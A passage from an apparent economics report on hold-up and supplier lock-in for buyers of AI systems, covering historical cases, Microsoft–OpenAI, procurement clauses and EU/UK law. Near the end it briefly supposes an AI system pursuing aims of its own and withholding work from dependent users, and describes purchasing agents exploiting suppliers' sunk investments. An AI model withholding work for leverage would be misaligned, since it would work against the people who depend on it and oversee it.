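Victor Goldberg later argued that the contract was legally unenforceable because Fisher had not really promised anything in return. According to Organizations and Markets' *GM-Fisher* (2008), Klein replied that this made no economic difference, since both companies had behaved as if the contract were binding.

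#### What survives

The broad version of the story is wrong. Fisher did not scatter its plants to inflate GM's bills, and there is little evidence that it deliberately used wasteful methods. A narrower version is still plausible, in which Fisher refused an investment that GM badly wanted at one very important site, when GM could not easily take its business elsewhere.

But Fisher had a good reason to refuse. A plant in Flint would have been of little use to anyone except GM, and GM could leave when the contract ended in 1929. Fisher may have been protecting itself from a future hold-up as much as holding up GM. Klein accepts that this fear was reasonable, but argues that Fisher could have asked for a longer contract and instead used its position to extract a large payment.

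The merger price is weak evidence of such a payment. The brothers received more than twice the value of their share of Fisher's net assets, but a very profitable company usually sells for more than its assets are worth. Sloan's testimony also came more than 25 years after the events, during an antitrust case against GM.

Whichever side is right, the case offers two lessons for AI customers. A large shareholding does not guarantee control, since GM owned 60% of its supplier and still could not get a plant built where it wanted. Full ownership does not prevent hold-up either, since the supplier's most valuable people still demanded more after GM bought the whole company.

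### Evidence from other industries

Statistical studies give better evidence than one disputed merger. Kirk Monteverde and David Teece (1982) examined 133 car components used by GM and Ford. The two companies were more likely to make a component themselves if developing it took a lot of engineering. Monteverde and Teece reasoned that a supplier that did this engineering would gain know-how that the carmaker could not easily transfer to anyone else. An outside AI developer that spends a year learning how an insurer settles claims would gain the same kind of know-how.

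Francine Lafontaine and Margaret Slade reviewed many such studies in 2007 and found strong evidence that firms integrate more when investments are specific. Joskow similarly found that coal contracts were longer when investments were specific. The property-rights theory is harder to test because a researcher has to know how much each side's investment matters, and most data sets describe only one side. The studies also mostly show what firms chose, not whether the choice helped them.

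Caffarra and colleagues found that several industries had moved away from owning their suppliers as technology became more modular and contracts improved. They also warn that a merged company may invest more partly because it can shut out competitors, which benefits the company but not necessarily anyone else.

Boeing made the fuselage of the 737 itself until 2005, when it sold its factory in Wichita, Kansas, and two in Oklahoma to the investment firm Onex for about $900 million in cash. The new company, Spirit AeroSystems, was Boeing's only source for the fuselage and got most of its revenue from Boeing, so each could hurt the other badly. They argued over prices for years. By 2023 Spirit was losing money, and Boeing agreed to pay more for some parts and help fund new tooling.

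In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 Max in flight. Spirit AeroSystems had delivered the fuselage with faulty rivets, and Boeing's factory had removed the panel so they could be repaired, then failed to replace the bolts that held it. In July 2024 Boeing agreed to buy Spirit back for $4.7 billion in shares, or about $8.3 billion including debt, and it completed the purchase in December 2025. Airbus took over the work Spirit had been doing for it.

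The theory offers one explanation for Spirit's troubles, which is that a supplier has little reason to spend money on better quality if it expects its customer to capture the benefit through bargaining. But the pandemic and the long grounding of the 737 Max also hurt Spirit, and a factory that Boeing already owned was at fault for the missing bolts. The case is better evidence of how long a buyer can stay dependent on a factory it has sold. Boeing had to advance Spirit hundreds of millions of dollars before the purchase because it could not let its supplier fail.

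### Forms of ownership open to an AI customer

#### Training a model

A customer that trains its own model from scratch gets the most control, because it decides when to change the model and can keep an old version for as long as it likes. Very few organizations outside the AI industry can afford to train and keep replacing a frontier model, but training a small model for a narrow task, such as sorting claims by type, may be realistic.

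A customer that owns the system also gives up what the provider learns from its other customers. Harada adds that bringing work in-house protects a specialized investment, but a firm that does so too early may never learn enough to make the investment more widely useful.

#### Adapting an open-weight model

An organization can get most of the same control by fine-tuning an open-weight model and running it on its own or rented machines. If the license allows this use, the original developer cannot raise the price of that copy later.

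An insurer that owns a fine-tuned model and rents computers from a cloud company is in much the same position as a manufacturer that owns the dies in its supplier's factory. The insurer can move the model to another cloud, but has to reconnect its records and repeat its security checks.

#### Buying shares in a provider

Shares in the provider offer much weaker protection. A shareholder gets back only its proportional share of any extra profit the provider makes from a price increase. Amazon paid $50 billion for about 5% of OpenAI, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. At that price, a 0.1% stake would cost an insurer about $1 billion. If OpenAI then charged the insurer an extra $27 million, the insurer's share of that would be at most $27,000.

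A large customer that buys shares in its AI provider may also be able to negotiate a board seat, a license or guaranteed capacity. Those rights provide most of the protection against hold-up, and the customer might be able to get some of them by contract without investing.

Buying a whole AI company gives control but can drive away other suppliers, as the Windsurf and Cursor cases show. If a bank bought a specialized AI firm, the firm's own model provider might be free to cancel.

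#### Sharing ownership with other users

Several insurers could jointly own a model for claims. They would split the costs of training and testing it, and none would have to worry about an outside owner raising the price. The property-rights theory's warning about joint ownership applies only partly here, because the problem in the example came from giving each side a veto. A group of customers can decide by majority vote, and can let any member that leaves take a copy of the model.

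In *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), Henry Hansmann argued that customer-owned firms work best when the owners want much the same thing. Insurers that handle similar claims might agree on what to improve in a shared AI system, but a hospital, a bank and a law firm probably would not. Competitors would also have to decide which records to share and make sure their cooperation did not break antitrust law.

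Banks have jointly owned shared infrastructure for decades. Swift, which carries payment messages between banks, is a cooperative owned by its users. It therefore has little reason to exploit them, but it still disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 and several Russian banks in 2022, when European law required it to. Insurers that jointly owned a model could lose access to it in the same way. Governments could also consider publicly owned models.

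### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI is the largest test of what a customer can gain by investing in its provider. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, starting in 2019. Microsoft built OpenAI's models into its own products and sold access to the models through its cloud service, Azure. OpenAI also relied on Microsoft for money and computing power.

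Under an unusual clause in their agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work." Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces how the companies tried to make the clause workable. A 2023 agreement reportedly tied AGI to systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors. A court would find that easier to apply than the charter's definition, but it would still have to judge how much a system could earn.

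Until October 2025, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft let OpenAI alone decide that it had reached AGI. Fortune reports that people saw this as possible leverage for ending or changing Microsoft's rights, and that Microsoft worried about a premature announcement. OpenAI never made one, but the clause could still affect negotiations because Microsoft had invested heavily and OpenAI controlled when the contract's most important term took effect.

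Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their agreement that month. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to confirm any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would have rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. These rights covered the model weights and the code for running them, so Microsoft could keep using a model without OpenAI's servers. Microsoft also held about 27% of OpenAI, worth roughly $135 billion, and could now pursue AGI alone or with others.

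OpenAI gained too, because Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. But OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

Under a second revision in April 2026, Microsoft kept its license until 2032, but the license was no longer exclusive, and OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress." Willison interprets this phrase as the end of the AGI clause. The companies had first let OpenAI judge whether AGI had arrived, then given that decision to a panel, and finally replaced it with dates. Customers can do the same with any contract term that depends on a provider's own judgment, such as when a model is "obsolete" or "unsafe."

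Microsoft's shares in OpenAI have probably been an excellent investment, but they did not remove its dependence on OpenAI as a supplier. While it has held them, Microsoft has also come to depend on OpenAI as a customer. It received $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 and was owed another $6 billion at the end of that year, according to *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) reports that OpenAI accounted for around 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue. If OpenAI left, Microsoft would have to find other uses for a great deal of computing capacity.

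Microsoft has also been building alternatives. In July 2026 it began using its own models instead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's for some features of its apps, according to *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026). In November it announced seven more in *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (Microsoft AI, 2026). Lower costs may be part of the reason, but Microsoft evidently thought it worthwhile to have its own models even though it already had a license to OpenAI's models and a quarter of its shares. Few other customers could afford the shares, the license and models of their own.

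### What an owner still depends on

#### Chips and computing capacity

Anthropic owns Claude but relies on other companies to run and sell it. Its October 2026 IPO prospectus shows that 47% of its 2025 sales went through Amazon and Google. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) reports that the share was 48% in the first nine months of 2026. If a cloud company dropped Claude, some of those customers could probably buy directly from Anthropic, so its permanent loss would be smaller than these figures suggest.

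Anthropic now relies less on individual customers. Two customers each provided 12% of its revenue in 2025, but none provided more than 10% in the first nine months of 2026.

Anthropic's supply of computing power may be harder to replace. The company has committed more than $100 billion over ten years to Amazon's cloud technology, according to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). It also has agreements with Google and the chip company Broadcom, and rents capacity from SpaceX. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts the SpaceX contract at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and notes that either side can cancel it.

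Amazon, Google and SpaceX supply Anthropic but also sell AI models that compete with Claude. Each could gain from a weaker Anthropic, but would also lose a very large customer. Amazon has another reason not to harm Anthropic, because it has invested at least $13 billion in the company and may add up to $20 billion more. Having several suppliers also helps Anthropic, though moving work between different kinds of chips takes engineering effort.

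An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says that if Anthropic ran short of computing capacity, it would have to limit usage, delay new customers or buy from more expensive sources. A customer could therefore face tighter limits or higher prices because of a dispute between its provider and a supplier the customer has never dealt with. Customers can gauge this risk by asking a provider how much of its computing comes from each supplier and how soon those contracts can end.

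An insurer that runs a modest open-weight model is in a better position than Anthropic in this respect because it needs far fewer chips and can rent suitable ones from many cloud companies.

#### Key staff

An organization that owns its model still depends on the people who know how to maintain it. If only two engineers at an insurer understand how the model was trained, they can ask for much higher pay, as the Fisher brothers did. Freeland recounts Klein's argument that mergers reduce this risk because know-how usually belongs to a whole team, and a threat by everyone to leave at once is rarely believable.

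After OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying they might move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. The board reinstated Altman within days. The employees were not asking for money, but their threat shows that a whole team can sometimes act together.

Hart's version of the theory helps explain why the threat was so strong. Hart thought that buying Fisher's factories would have weakened the bargaining position of Fisher's employees, because they could not easily find similar equipment elsewhere. OpenAI's employees could find it at Microsoft, which had the computers and a license to much of the technology. An insurer's engineers could also find suitable machines and open-weight models at many other companies, so the insurer's best protection is to have several people who can do each job and to keep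 good records of how they trained and tested the model.

#### Later upgrades

A model that nobody can withdraw can still become obsolete. If the developer of an open-weight model keeps its next version closed, the insurer's competitors could have better systems within a year or two. The insurer would then have to adapt a different model and repeat much of its testing, or go back to renting. Owners therefore need the same portable test cases and records as customers who rent.

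### What ownership would cost the insurer

Suppose the insurer could adapt an open-weight model that yields $24 million a year and costs $5 million a year to run and maintain. It would net $19 million a year, compared with $24 million after fees from its present provider's system. Owning the system would leave the insurer $10 million worse off over two years, before counting the cost of building it.

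In return, the insurer would no longer risk a demand of up to $27 million. The $10 million is worth paying only if the chance of a demand, multiplied by the share of the $27 million that the insurer would concede, is more than about 0.37. If the insurer expected to concede half, it would have to believe that a demand was at least 74% likely. At the earlier estimate of 20%, ownership would avoid an expected loss of only $2.7 million.

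The possibility of a sudden cutoff does not change the answer by itself. A 10% chance of losing the full $27 million adds $2.7 million to the benefit, bringing it to $5.4 million. The chance of a cutoff would have to reach about 27% for the total benefit to cover the $10 million. Ownership looks even worse if the provider has already promised six months' notice on the old terms. The provider could then demand at most $15 million, so even a certain demand would cost the insurer only $7.5 million if it conceded half.

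The result depends heavily on how good the owned model is.

| Yearly value of the owned model's work | Cost of owning over two years | Chance of a demand needed if the insurer concedes half |
|---|---|---|
| $24m | $10m | 74% |
| $26m | $6m | 44% |
| $28m | $2m | 15% |

At the original 20% chance, the owned model would have to yield nearly $27.7 million a year to be worth its running costs. That may be realistic for simple work, as Verint found when an open-weight model matched the small model it was replacing. It is less likely for tasks that need the newest models.

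Sharing the costs would also help. Suppose $3 million of the $5 million goes to training and testing, and ten insurers split that part equally. Each would then pay $2.3 million a year, and the two-year cost of owning the $24 million model would fall from $10 million to $4.6 million. To justify owning it, the insurer would still need to put the chance of a demand at about 34%, and the group would have to spend some of the savings on administration.

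An insurer could get the security of an owned model by keeping one as the $3 million warm standby described earlier, while still renting the better system for normal work. Using an owned model every day makes more sense for an organization whose records cannot leave its own machines, or one that needs the same version of a model for many years.

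## What governments can do as buyers and as regulators

A public body is often easier to hold up than a firm of the same size. An insurer that loses its AI system can stop selling new policies for a month, but a benefits office has to keep paying people and a court can't turn defendants away. Public bodies are also slower to change supplier, because they usually have to advertise a large contract, score the bids against published criteria and give the losers time to object before signing.

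National governments also have powers that no firm has. They can change the law, and some can order a company to supply them in an emergency. The US government can use a patented invention without the owner's permission if it pays reasonable compensation. That right is of little use against the provider of a closed AI model, because the weights are secret and an agency could not recreate them from a patent. Public hospitals and school districts have none of these powers, even though they have the duties of public bodies.

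### The Post Office's attempts to leave Horizon

The best-documented case of a public body struggling to leave a supplier involves older software, Fujitsu's Horizon system. Britain's state-owned Post Office has run its branch accounts on Horizon for more than 20 years. Faults in Horizon led to the wrongful prosecution of at least 900 people who ran branches, so the Post Office had a strong reason to replace it.

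In 2021 the Post Office extended its contract with Fujitsu to March 2024, with an option for one more year, according to a notice on the government's Find a Tender website. The new terms gave the Post Office a way to access some of Fujitsu's intellectual property and provided for Fujitsu to help transfer the work to a new supplier.

The Post Office planned to switch to its own software, New Branch IT, by March 2024 at an initial cost of £200 million. Asian Trader's *Post Office renews Fujitsu deal; Scandal's oldest victim slams 'paltry' compensation* reports that the cost rose to as much as £2 billion. According to a later notice on Find a Tender, significant delays were apparent by October 2023. The Fujitsu contract then had 17 months left, too little time for the Post Office to complete the move.

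The Post Office paid £40.8 million to keep Horizon until March 2026, according to Asian Trader's *Post Office Horizon scandal victims criticise £40M Fujitsu contract extension*. It then agreed to pay another £41 million, before tax, for the year to March 2027, as it confirmed in reply to a freedom of information request.

By then the Post Office had given up on New Branch IT. Its new plan set aside £322.8 million for a company to provide services and £169.2 million for replacement software, according to TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system*. Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time* (2026) reports that the Post Office delayed signing the software contract three times. In August 2026, OneView Commerce (2026) announced that it had won the contract.

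Fujitsu's price barely changed between the two extensions, so these figures are no evidence that it exploited the Post Office's weakness. The scandal may have restrained it, since any large increase would have caused an outcry. The roughly £82 million for two extra years was mostly the ordinary price of a service the Post Office no longer wanted. A supplier that cared less about its reputation could probably have asked for much more.

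Public procurement law may also have weakened the Post Office's position. British rules let a public body extend a contract without a new competition if changing supplier would be impractical for economic or technical reasons, but the body must publish those reasons. Anyone, including Fujitsu, can therefore read in the Find a Tender notice for the 2026 extension why the Post Office could not leave in time. A private firm would keep that information to itself. Fujitsu probably knew already, but a provider with thousands of customers may not otherwise know which of them cannot leave.

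The Post Office now plans to have a different company run Horizon while it develops the replacement, a spokeswoman told The Independent. This lets it change supplier without waiting to replace the system, which takes longer. A public body could do the same with an open-weight model by moving it to another host. With a closed model, it would have to change supplier and model at the same time, unless the provider let someone else run the model.

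### Spare parts without drawings

Prices can rise when a buyer has no alternative supplier, as happened with American military spare parts. In February 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general reported on 47 parts the military had bought from TransDigm, a company that acquires makers of specialized aircraft components. The auditors treated a profit of up to 15% as reasonable, but TransDigm made between 17% and 4,451% on 46 of the parts. The excess came to $16.1 million on contracts worth $29.7 million, so by this standard the military had paid more than twice a reasonable price.

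The officials who agreed to these prices had followed the rules. Most of the orders were too small to trigger the law that makes suppliers certify their costs, and TransDigm generally refused when officials asked for cost figures anyway. Officials often could compare a price only with earlier prices for the same part, which could already have been too high. The aircraft were the sunk investment, since the military had bought them years before and they were worth much less without the parts.

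TransDigm disputed the auditors' method but refunded the $16.1 million after a congressional hearing in May 2019. A second audit, in December 2021, found at least $20.8 million of excess profit on 105 parts. Many of those contracts probably predated the refund, so the second audit is not good evidence that the company kept making excess profits afterward. Both audits came years after the military had paid, and a refund that depends on embarrassing the supplier gives buyers little protection.

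The military often couldn't invite other manufacturers to make a part because it lacked the drawings or the right to share them. GAO reported in 2006 that the Army and Air Force had trouble maintaining seven weapon systems, including the C-17 transport plane and the Stryker armored vehicle, because they lacked rights to technical data. In 2023 it found that the military still relied heavily on contractors to maintain the F-35 because its access to such data was limited.

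A program manager who leaves these rights out of the original contract saves money immediately, but a successor pays higher prices years later. An agency buying AI has the same incentive to leave out exit terms.

An AI model's weights are its closest equivalent to design drawings, but an agency can rarely buy them. The agency can still insist on owning its test cases, training examples and records, so that it can adopt a competitor's model more quickly.

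### What US agencies have to ask for

The main federal guidance on buying AI is *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), memorandum M-25-22 from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House agency that oversees federal spending. In it, Vought warns agencies about "significant and costly dependencies on a single vendor." The memorandum covers contracts from solicitations issued 180 days or more after April 3, 2025, and options to extend older contracts after that date.

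Agencies must include contract terms that reduce the risk that switching vendors will become too expensive. These terms can require the vendor to pass on its knowledge, make data and models portable, give the agency rights to code and models produced under the contract, and be open about licensing and prices. Agencies must also test systems on their own data, which the vendor should not be able to see. They are encouraged, though not required, to make vendors restore the previous version if a new one performs badly.

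A footnote on comparing bids suggests favoring vendors that don't impose minimum spending, tie one product to another, or offer discounts for concentrating purchases with them. This is sensible because a discount for exclusivity pays the agency to weaken its own outside option.

The memorandum leaves the choice of protections to each agency and does not require a second supplier or an exit drill. It also excludes the intelligence agencies and AI used in national security systems. It would therefore not have covered the classified systems in which the Pentagon came to depend on Claude.

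#### The 2026 contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, has since written a standard clause for large language models. It published a first full draft in March 2026 and a milder one in June. In *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, Will (2026) reports that the final version was a "class deviation," a change that applies before the formal rulemaking is complete. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, and officials may add it to existing ones. GSA also planned to include it in a November update to its main catalog of contracts, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

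The clause's most useful protection applies when a contractor retires a model. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) explains that the contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new models side by side for at least 30 days, or 15 for a minor version. The agency can run its own tests on the system its staff use. If the contractor identifies a change that makes the system noticeably worse, it must report the change within seven days.

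Thirty days is enough to find out whether a replacement works, but not to move a complicated system to another provider. The Pentagon had not quite finished its move after six months. The promise is also weaker when an agency buys through a reseller or integrator that doesn't control the model, as many agencies do. That contractor only has to pass on the developer's notice within five business days and do its best to arrange access to the successor.

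Data rules can make it easier or harder for an agency to switch suppliers. The June draft required contractors to provide data in open formats that other systems can read, but did not require them to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). The final clause requires the contractor to delete the agency's data at the end of a contract, along with anything custom-built from it, including fine-tuned weights and search indexes, unless the agency directs otherwise in writing. This protects privacy, but an agency that forgets to ask for copies first could lose the work it would most like to reuse.

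None of these rules limits what a provider can charge at renewal, an issue agencies already face. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1 for a year. *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI* (Robles, 2026) reports that OpenAI moved to usage-based pricing in September 2026, when Anthropic's and Google's deals were about to expire. Nobody could have expected the $1 price to last, so the change is not by itself evidence of hold-up. But the deals encouraged agencies to build habits around products without knowing what they would later cost.

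A government buys through many agencies, so it can compare what they pay and more easily spot a vendor that overcharges long-time users. The White House's *Reinforcing Transparency Accountability and Oversight of Federal Technology* (2026) tells agencies to ask technology vendors how much the agency uses each product and what it pays, and to require this information in new contracts. If an agency that has used a system for years pays far more than one that has just started, officials can ask why. The TransDigm auditors had to reconstruct this kind of information afterward.

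#### How hard a government should push

The March draft would have given the government a license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and overridden the provider's terms, as Baker Botts noted. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June draft limited the license to the work described in the contract. The June draft also capped the contractor's liability for the cost of removing a system after a termination for cause, and the final clause set the cap at 25% of the order.

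One remaining concern is that the government can now suspend its use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft tied suspension to performance problems. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) that the clause still leaves some room for an official "to attempt to force the hand of a vendor," though less than the earlier drafts did. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a trade group, said parts of the clause could discourage technology companies from selling to the government.

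Demanding terms make lock-in worse if they drive suppliers away. An agency with three willing bidders and modest exit terms is probably safer than one with perfect terms and a single bidder. The strongest case is for terms that place little burden on a provider unless it exploits its position, such as notice, a period when the old and new versions are both available, and export of the agency's own records. A right to use the model for any lawful purpose burdens the provider immediately and does not help the agency leave.

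### Three laws on dependence and switching

Governments can also regulate other people's contracts. Three European and British laws deal with dependence on technology suppliers, though legislators wrote them mainly with cloud computing in mind.

#### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms in the EU since January 17, 2025. It requires a firm that uses an outside computing service for a critical or important function to have an exit plan. The firm must identify alternatives, plan how it would move its data and work, and test and regularly review the plan. The contract must require the supplier to keep the service running during a transition period.

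Before signing, the firm must also consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the firm already depends too heavily on that supplier or companies connected to it. DORA still allows a bank to put all its essential work with one provider if the bank has weighed the alternatives and can show that it could leave.

A hosted AI model fits the broad definition of a computing service in the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), so a European insurer that used one to settle claims would need an exit plan. The transition period DORA requires works like a notice clause, but DORA does not set its length or price, so the insurer would still have to negotiate both.

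The model's provider comes under direct supervision only if the European authorities designate it as critical. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. Supervisors can inspect a designated company, recommend changes and fine it for failing to cooperate. If it ignores the recommendations, national authorities can, as a last resort, order financial firms to stop using it. This power is hard to use against an irreplaceable supplier, because customers would suffer the interruption that the law exists to prevent.

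#### The EU Data Act

The Data Act, which has applied since September 12, 2025, gives customers of cloud and similar services the right to switch providers. A provider can require no more than two months' notice and then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if 30 days is not technically feasible. It must keep the service running during the move. Providers can charge no more than the switch costs them, and from January 12, 2027, they can't charge for it. Contracts can still include penalties for ending a fixed term early.

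The Act covers services that give customers access on demand to a shared, adjustable pool of computing resources. It doesn't mention AI models, but a model that many customers reach through a provider's cloud probably qualifies. Providers have lighter obligations for services built mainly for one customer, so a government that buys a heavily customized system might get less protection than one that buys a standard chatbot.

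Customers have the right to take the data they put in and the data their use produced, but not the provider's trade secrets. An agency could therefore take its prompts, records and training examples, but it probably could not demand the weights of a fine-tuned closed model.

Abolishing exit fees removes only a small part of the cost of leaving. Most of the $9 million that the hypothetical insurer would spend on moving goes to its own work, and the Act does not affect the quality of the next best model. The Act also protects only customers who choose to leave, so it does not help those whose provider drops them, as Anthropic dropped Windsurf.

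#### The UK's critical third parties regime

Britain regulates the suppliers instead of relying mainly on their customers. Under rules in force since January 1, 2025, the Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the two main financial regulators then supervise the services it sells to financial firms. The company must map what those services depend on, test how it would cope with disruption, report serious incidents and prepare for an orderly end to the service.

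The rules can apply to AI providers, but only after the Treasury designates them. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated anyone, and urged it to designate major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. The Treasury can designate only providers that are important to the whole financial system. A provider could be irreplaceable to one insurer, or to every local council in the country, without meeting that test.

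| Law | Who has the main duties | Are AI model providers covered? | Effect on a price demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | The financial firm | Their service is, through the customer's duties; direct supervision only after designation | Indirect, by making the firm readier to leave |
| EU Data Act | The provider | Probably, if the model runs as a shared cloud service | Cuts exit fees, but not the customer's own work |
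| UK critical third parties | The designated supplier | Only after designation | Little; it concerns disruption |

None of the three caps prices. DORA is probably the most useful against hold-up because it makes firms prepare an alternative before they are under pressure to switch. A government could apply the same duty to its own departments, starting with those that pay benefits, treat patients or answer emergency calls.

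### What a government might own

In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) argue that the US military has given up too much by renting its AI. They point out that Palantir owns the Maven targeting platform, although taxpayers paid for its development. They want the government to rebuild its own expertise, especially in managing data, even though this would be inefficient at first. They do not propose that it stop buying commercial technology.

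The most ambitious option is a publicly funded model. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center released one, Apertus, in September 2025. They published its weights, training code and data recipes, so no company can withdraw it. The wider Swiss project had more than 20 million francs in funding, plus time on a supercomputer that cost about 100 million. A European consortium, OpenEuroLLM, has a budget of €37.4 million over three years. By comparison, Stanford University's AI Index estimated that Google spent $191 million on computing alone to train its 2023 model Gemini Ultra.

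That difference in spending affects quality. The larger version of Apertus scored about 67% on a set of general language tests, level with Llama 3.1 70B. Meta had released that model more than a year earlier, and it was already behind the best closed models. The gap would be wider for programming or long agent tasks, which need much more training of a different kind. Apertus may still be good enough to sort letters or translate forms, and it covers languages that commercial providers neglect.

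A government could also own or reserve computers and run whatever model is best on them. Britain spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips, which opened fully in 2025. Spread over five years, that is £45 million a year before electricity and staff, slightly more than the cost of one year of Horizon. Researchers use the machine in normal times, but a government could reserve the right to take over part of such a system in an emergency.

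Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. Computers that can run any open-weight model therefore give a government a much better fallback than a single public model that it must keep paying to improve. In practice, the choice of models may be narrower because the GSA clause applies some of its rules on foreign control to ordinary open-weight models. It exempts "fully open" models, which publish their code and data as well as their weights, from those rules. A federal contractor could therefore find it easier to use a fully open model such as Apertus than a stronger Chinese model such as Qwen.

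The third option is to buy the right to run a private model on the state's own machines. Since 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory has run an OpenAI reasoning model on its Venado supercomputer. There is no performance gap at first. As with the Pentagon's copy of Claude, the provider can't switch the model off from outside, but the copy becomes outdated without updates. The government also needs enough computing capacity to run it. The price is negotiated, and a provider will probably ask a lot for trusting someone else with its weights.

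| Option | Example of cost | Performance gap | What the government still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly funded model | €37.4m over three years for OpenEuroLLM | A year or more behind at release in the case of Apertus | Continued funding and skilled staff |
| Reserved computing capacity | £225m for Isambard-AI | About three months with the best open-weight models, as of late 2025 | Chips, and developers who keep publishing weights |
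| Right to run a private model | Negotiated, plus machines | None at first, then growing | The provider, for new versions |

If a government only wants protection against hold-up, reserving computing capacity to run a tested open-weight model looks like the best value, because a fallback doesn't need to match the main system. Where a drop in quality would be dangerous, a right to run the private model is worth adding. The case for a public model rests more on language, openness and keeping skilled people in the country, though it also gives the government some bargaining power.

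### When the government is the threat

Governments can also disrupt access to AI systems themselves. Foreign buyers may see them as the most likely cause of disruption, and the events of 2026 gave them good reason. The June export-control directive was meant to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and the law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not tell which users were American, so it shut out everyone. HSF Kramer thinks the episode raises real doubts about whether businesses outside the United States should rely on American AI. Haefner (2026) similarly complains in *AI’s biggest risk is becoming a geopolitical dependency* that executives choose models without asking who ultimately controls them.

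European officials had worried about this before. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to a Microsoft email account after the US imposed sanctions. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. Later that year, the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product.

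However, the US government lifted the June controls in under three weeks, and there is no public evidence that it used them to win concessions from a foreign customer. A European provider also answers to a government, and DORA lets regulators order banks to stop using a supplier. Moving to a domestic model changes which government can interfere, which may matter a lot to a defense ministry but very little to a hotel chain.

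A state-owned computer does not remove the dependence entirely. The Swiss and British machines both run on chips from Nvidia, an American company. However, chips a government already has keep working after an export ban, whereas a hosted model can stop within hours. A foreign government that owns its machines and has a copy of the weights would have years to adjust.

The risk that the US government will suddenly cut off access also harms the United States, because foreign customers who expect a cutoff will build less around American models. When the US Treasury imposes sanctions, it often allows a few weeks or months for existing business to wind down. An export order on an AI model could allow similar time for hospitals, utilities and other essential users that already rely on it. Officials would find that delay hard to accept if they thought the model was dangerous in anyone's hands, but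 most disputes over access are not that urgent.

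## When the AI system itself has the leverage

In every case so far, a company or a government made the demands. The AI system itself could also be the obstacle, in three ways that are easy to confuse. A model may decline work because its developer trained it to. An AI agent may bargain hard because another firm told it to. More speculatively, a system might pursue aims of its own and withhold work from people who can't manage without it. Only the last would be hold-up by the AI system, and there is no well-documented case of it.

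### Limits that a developer trains in

Suppose an insurer asks its claims model to search a claimant's social media for signs of a hidden illness, and the model refuses. The refusal may be inconvenient, but it comes with no demand, and no payment to the model would change it. The insurer's dispute is with the developer, because the developer can train the model differently or offer a version with looser limits.

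Such limits can still give the developer leverage. If a new version refuses a task that the old one performed, the insurer gets less for its money under the same contract, and the developer could charge for an exemption, which would be ordinary hold-up by a provider. The insurer can catch these changes early by including its most sensitive routine tasks in the tests it runs on each new version.

Anthropic's two prohibitions on the Pentagon's use of Claude existed only in the contract. A limit trained into Claude would have applied even on classified networks, where Anthropic couldn't see what the military was asking. But training in such a limit might count as a supply chain risk under the D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate," which ignores a supplier's motive.

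### Agents that bargain for other firms

When a firm's purchasing agent exploits a supplier's sunk investment, it is the firm that holds up the supplier and keeps the proceeds. The agent may just do this more consistently than a person would. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, newly started buyer agents offered at most $1,000 for an adapted item worth $22,000 to them, and sellers fared no better when the same model played both sides.

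Agents may also have more information about the other side. A provider's sales manager may not realize which customers have dismantled their old systems, but an agent that can read years of usage records and support requests could make a good guess. A customer that uses its provider's own model to plan a renewal also puts its negotiating position on the provider's machines. The insurer would be wise to calculate its $27 million exposure elsewhere, or at least make sure the contract forbids the provider from using what it learns that way.

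### Could a system hold up its own users?

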